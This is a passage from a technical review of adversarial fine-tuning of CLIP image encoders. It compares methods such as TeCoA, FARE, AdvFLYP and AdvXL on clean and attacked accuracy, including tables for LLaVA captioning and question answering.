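Xing and colleagues credit both the loss and the web data for their results, but their tests suggest that detailed captions contributed most. In the supplement to *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, they applied CLIP's loss to ImageNet with plain class names. That gave 51.7% clean and 31.2% robust accuracy, no real improvement on TeCoA. They then had a small vision-language model describe every ImageNet picture and used both penalties. Robust accuracy rose to 36.9%, 3.0 points above PMG-AFT. Moving from captioned ImageNet pictures to web pictures added only 0.8 points.

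Clean and robust accuracy both rose steadily as Xing and colleagues added web image-text pairs, up to the full million. But no version trained at 1/255 withstood much larger attacks. At 4/255, AdvFLYP had about 4% robust accuracy and TeCoA had 2.5%.

### Whether staying close to CLIP limits robustness

FARE preserves zero-shot ability by preserving CLIP's features. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that fine-tuning cannot change the cosine similarity between a picture and any text by more than

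$$\frac{2\,\|\phi_{\text{new}}(x) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}$$

so a small enough change in the features leaves the zero-shot answers intact. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this restriction also limits how robust the encoder can become.

The image encoders were tested inside LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. Some were trained with FARE or Sim-CLIP, similar methods that keep an encoder close to CLIP. Others came from AdvXL, the large-scale adversarial training behind the 71.0% ImageNet record. Some of the AdvXL encoders had only adversarial CLIP-style pretraining on web captions, and others also had adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. An ordinary ViT-B had adversarial training on ImageNet alone.

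The caption scores below are CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The question scores are percentages. The attacked columns show scores under an ensemble of APGD attacks at 8/255. The evaluation uses 500 pictures from each dataset.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
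| CLIP ViT-L | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE ViT-L | ImageNet, held close to CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP ViT-L | ImageNet, held close to CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | Web captions, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web captions only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the FARE network, but under attack it scored 28.5 points higher on captioning and 11.7 points higher on question answering. It also did better on clean images. A robust encoder can evidently keep most of what CLIP can do.

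The comparison is weaker evidence about the restriction itself. FARE trained adversarially for two epochs on ImageNet, while AdvXL trained adversarially on a web collection about a thousand times larger. Malik and colleagues also describe FARE and Sim-CLIP as plug-and-play encoders, so LLaVA may have had additional training to suit AdvXL's encoders but not to suit FARE's or Sim-CLIP's. Any of these differences could produce the gap even if the restriction had no effect.

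AdvFLYP offers a smaller but better controlled test. At 1/255, adding only the penalty on features, which pulls them mildly towards the original ones, raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left robust accuracy at about 35%. FARE's restriction is stricter, and a pull that is harmless at 1/255 might still reduce robustness at 8/255. Settling the question would require training one encoder on the same web pictures at 8/255, with and without the restriction.

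Malik and colleagues also tested zero-shot robustness more directly by training a linear map from each encoder's features to CLIP's and attacking the result at 1/255. The two AdvXL encoders they tested did well across datasets, while four networks adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did clearly worse. The pretraining datasets again differ greatly in size, so captions may not be the only reason for the gap.

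Adversarially training LLaVA's other parts while keeping the standard CLIP encoder frozen reduced caption scores on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the ensemble attack was zero. Linear probing on standard checkpoints had failed similarly because the frozen image features remained easy to attack in both cases.

### Loss from the attack and loss from the data

Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet exposes a general model to attacks and also trains it on a narrower set of pictures and texts. Xing and colleagues partly separated these two effects by fine-tuning CLIP without any attack, once on 100,000 ImageNet pictures and once on 100,000 captioned web pictures. Average clean accuracy over the 14 datasets fell from 62.0% to 60.5% with ImageNet and rose to 62.1% with the web pictures.

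TeCoA lost 10.7 points in total on the same datasets. Based on the control, the narrow data accounts for about 15% of that loss, though the share varies a lot between datasets.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet with TeCoA | Share of the loss found without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 51.4 | 15% |
| Cars | 52.1 | 46.6 | 34.1 | 31% |
| Food | 83.8 | 78.0 | 55.8 | 21% |
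| CIFAR-10 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 70.6 | 5% |

Narrow data matters most for cars and food, where the model must tell apart many similar things that ImageNet's labels do not distinguish. CIFAR-10's ten broad classes, such as cats and ships, are close to what ImageNet covers.

The 15% estimate is probably too low, because the control used less than a tenth of the ImageNet pictures and half the learning rate, so the network had less opportunity to forget. The web data allow a closer comparison, because Xing and colleagues also trained the full AdvFLYP on 100,000 pairs. It reached 53.7% clean accuracy, 8.5 points below the run without attacks, although the two runs differed in some settings.

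Robustness did not require all of the rest of TeCoA's loss, either. On the ViT-B/32 at 1/255, Schlarmann and colleagues' TeCoA lost 11.0 points of zero-shot accuracy and FARE lost 3.6. Both were trained on the same ImageNet pictures and had nearly the same robust accuracy at that perturbation size, so most of TeCoA's loss there came from training towards class names.

Raising the perturbation from 1/255 to 4/255 lowered FARE's clean accuracy by a further 11.9 points, about three quarters of its total drop at 4/255. The images and loss function did not change, so this is the clearest measure of how a larger perturbation affects clean accuracy. Better data and a better loss function could therefore preserve most of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy at 1/255, but there is less evidence that they would be enough at 4/255.

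Narrow data can also harm an encoder that is already robust. Malik and colleagues tested the AdvXL-H encoder with and without its final adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. This stage lowered its average caption score from 100.0 to 82.9 on clean pictures and from 44.2 to 32.9 under the ensemble attack. The damage was greatest on questions about writing in pictures, such as signs and labels, where clean accuracy fell from 42.3% to 21.0%. Naming ImageNet's objects rarely requires reading, so fine-tuning on them does little to preserve that skill.
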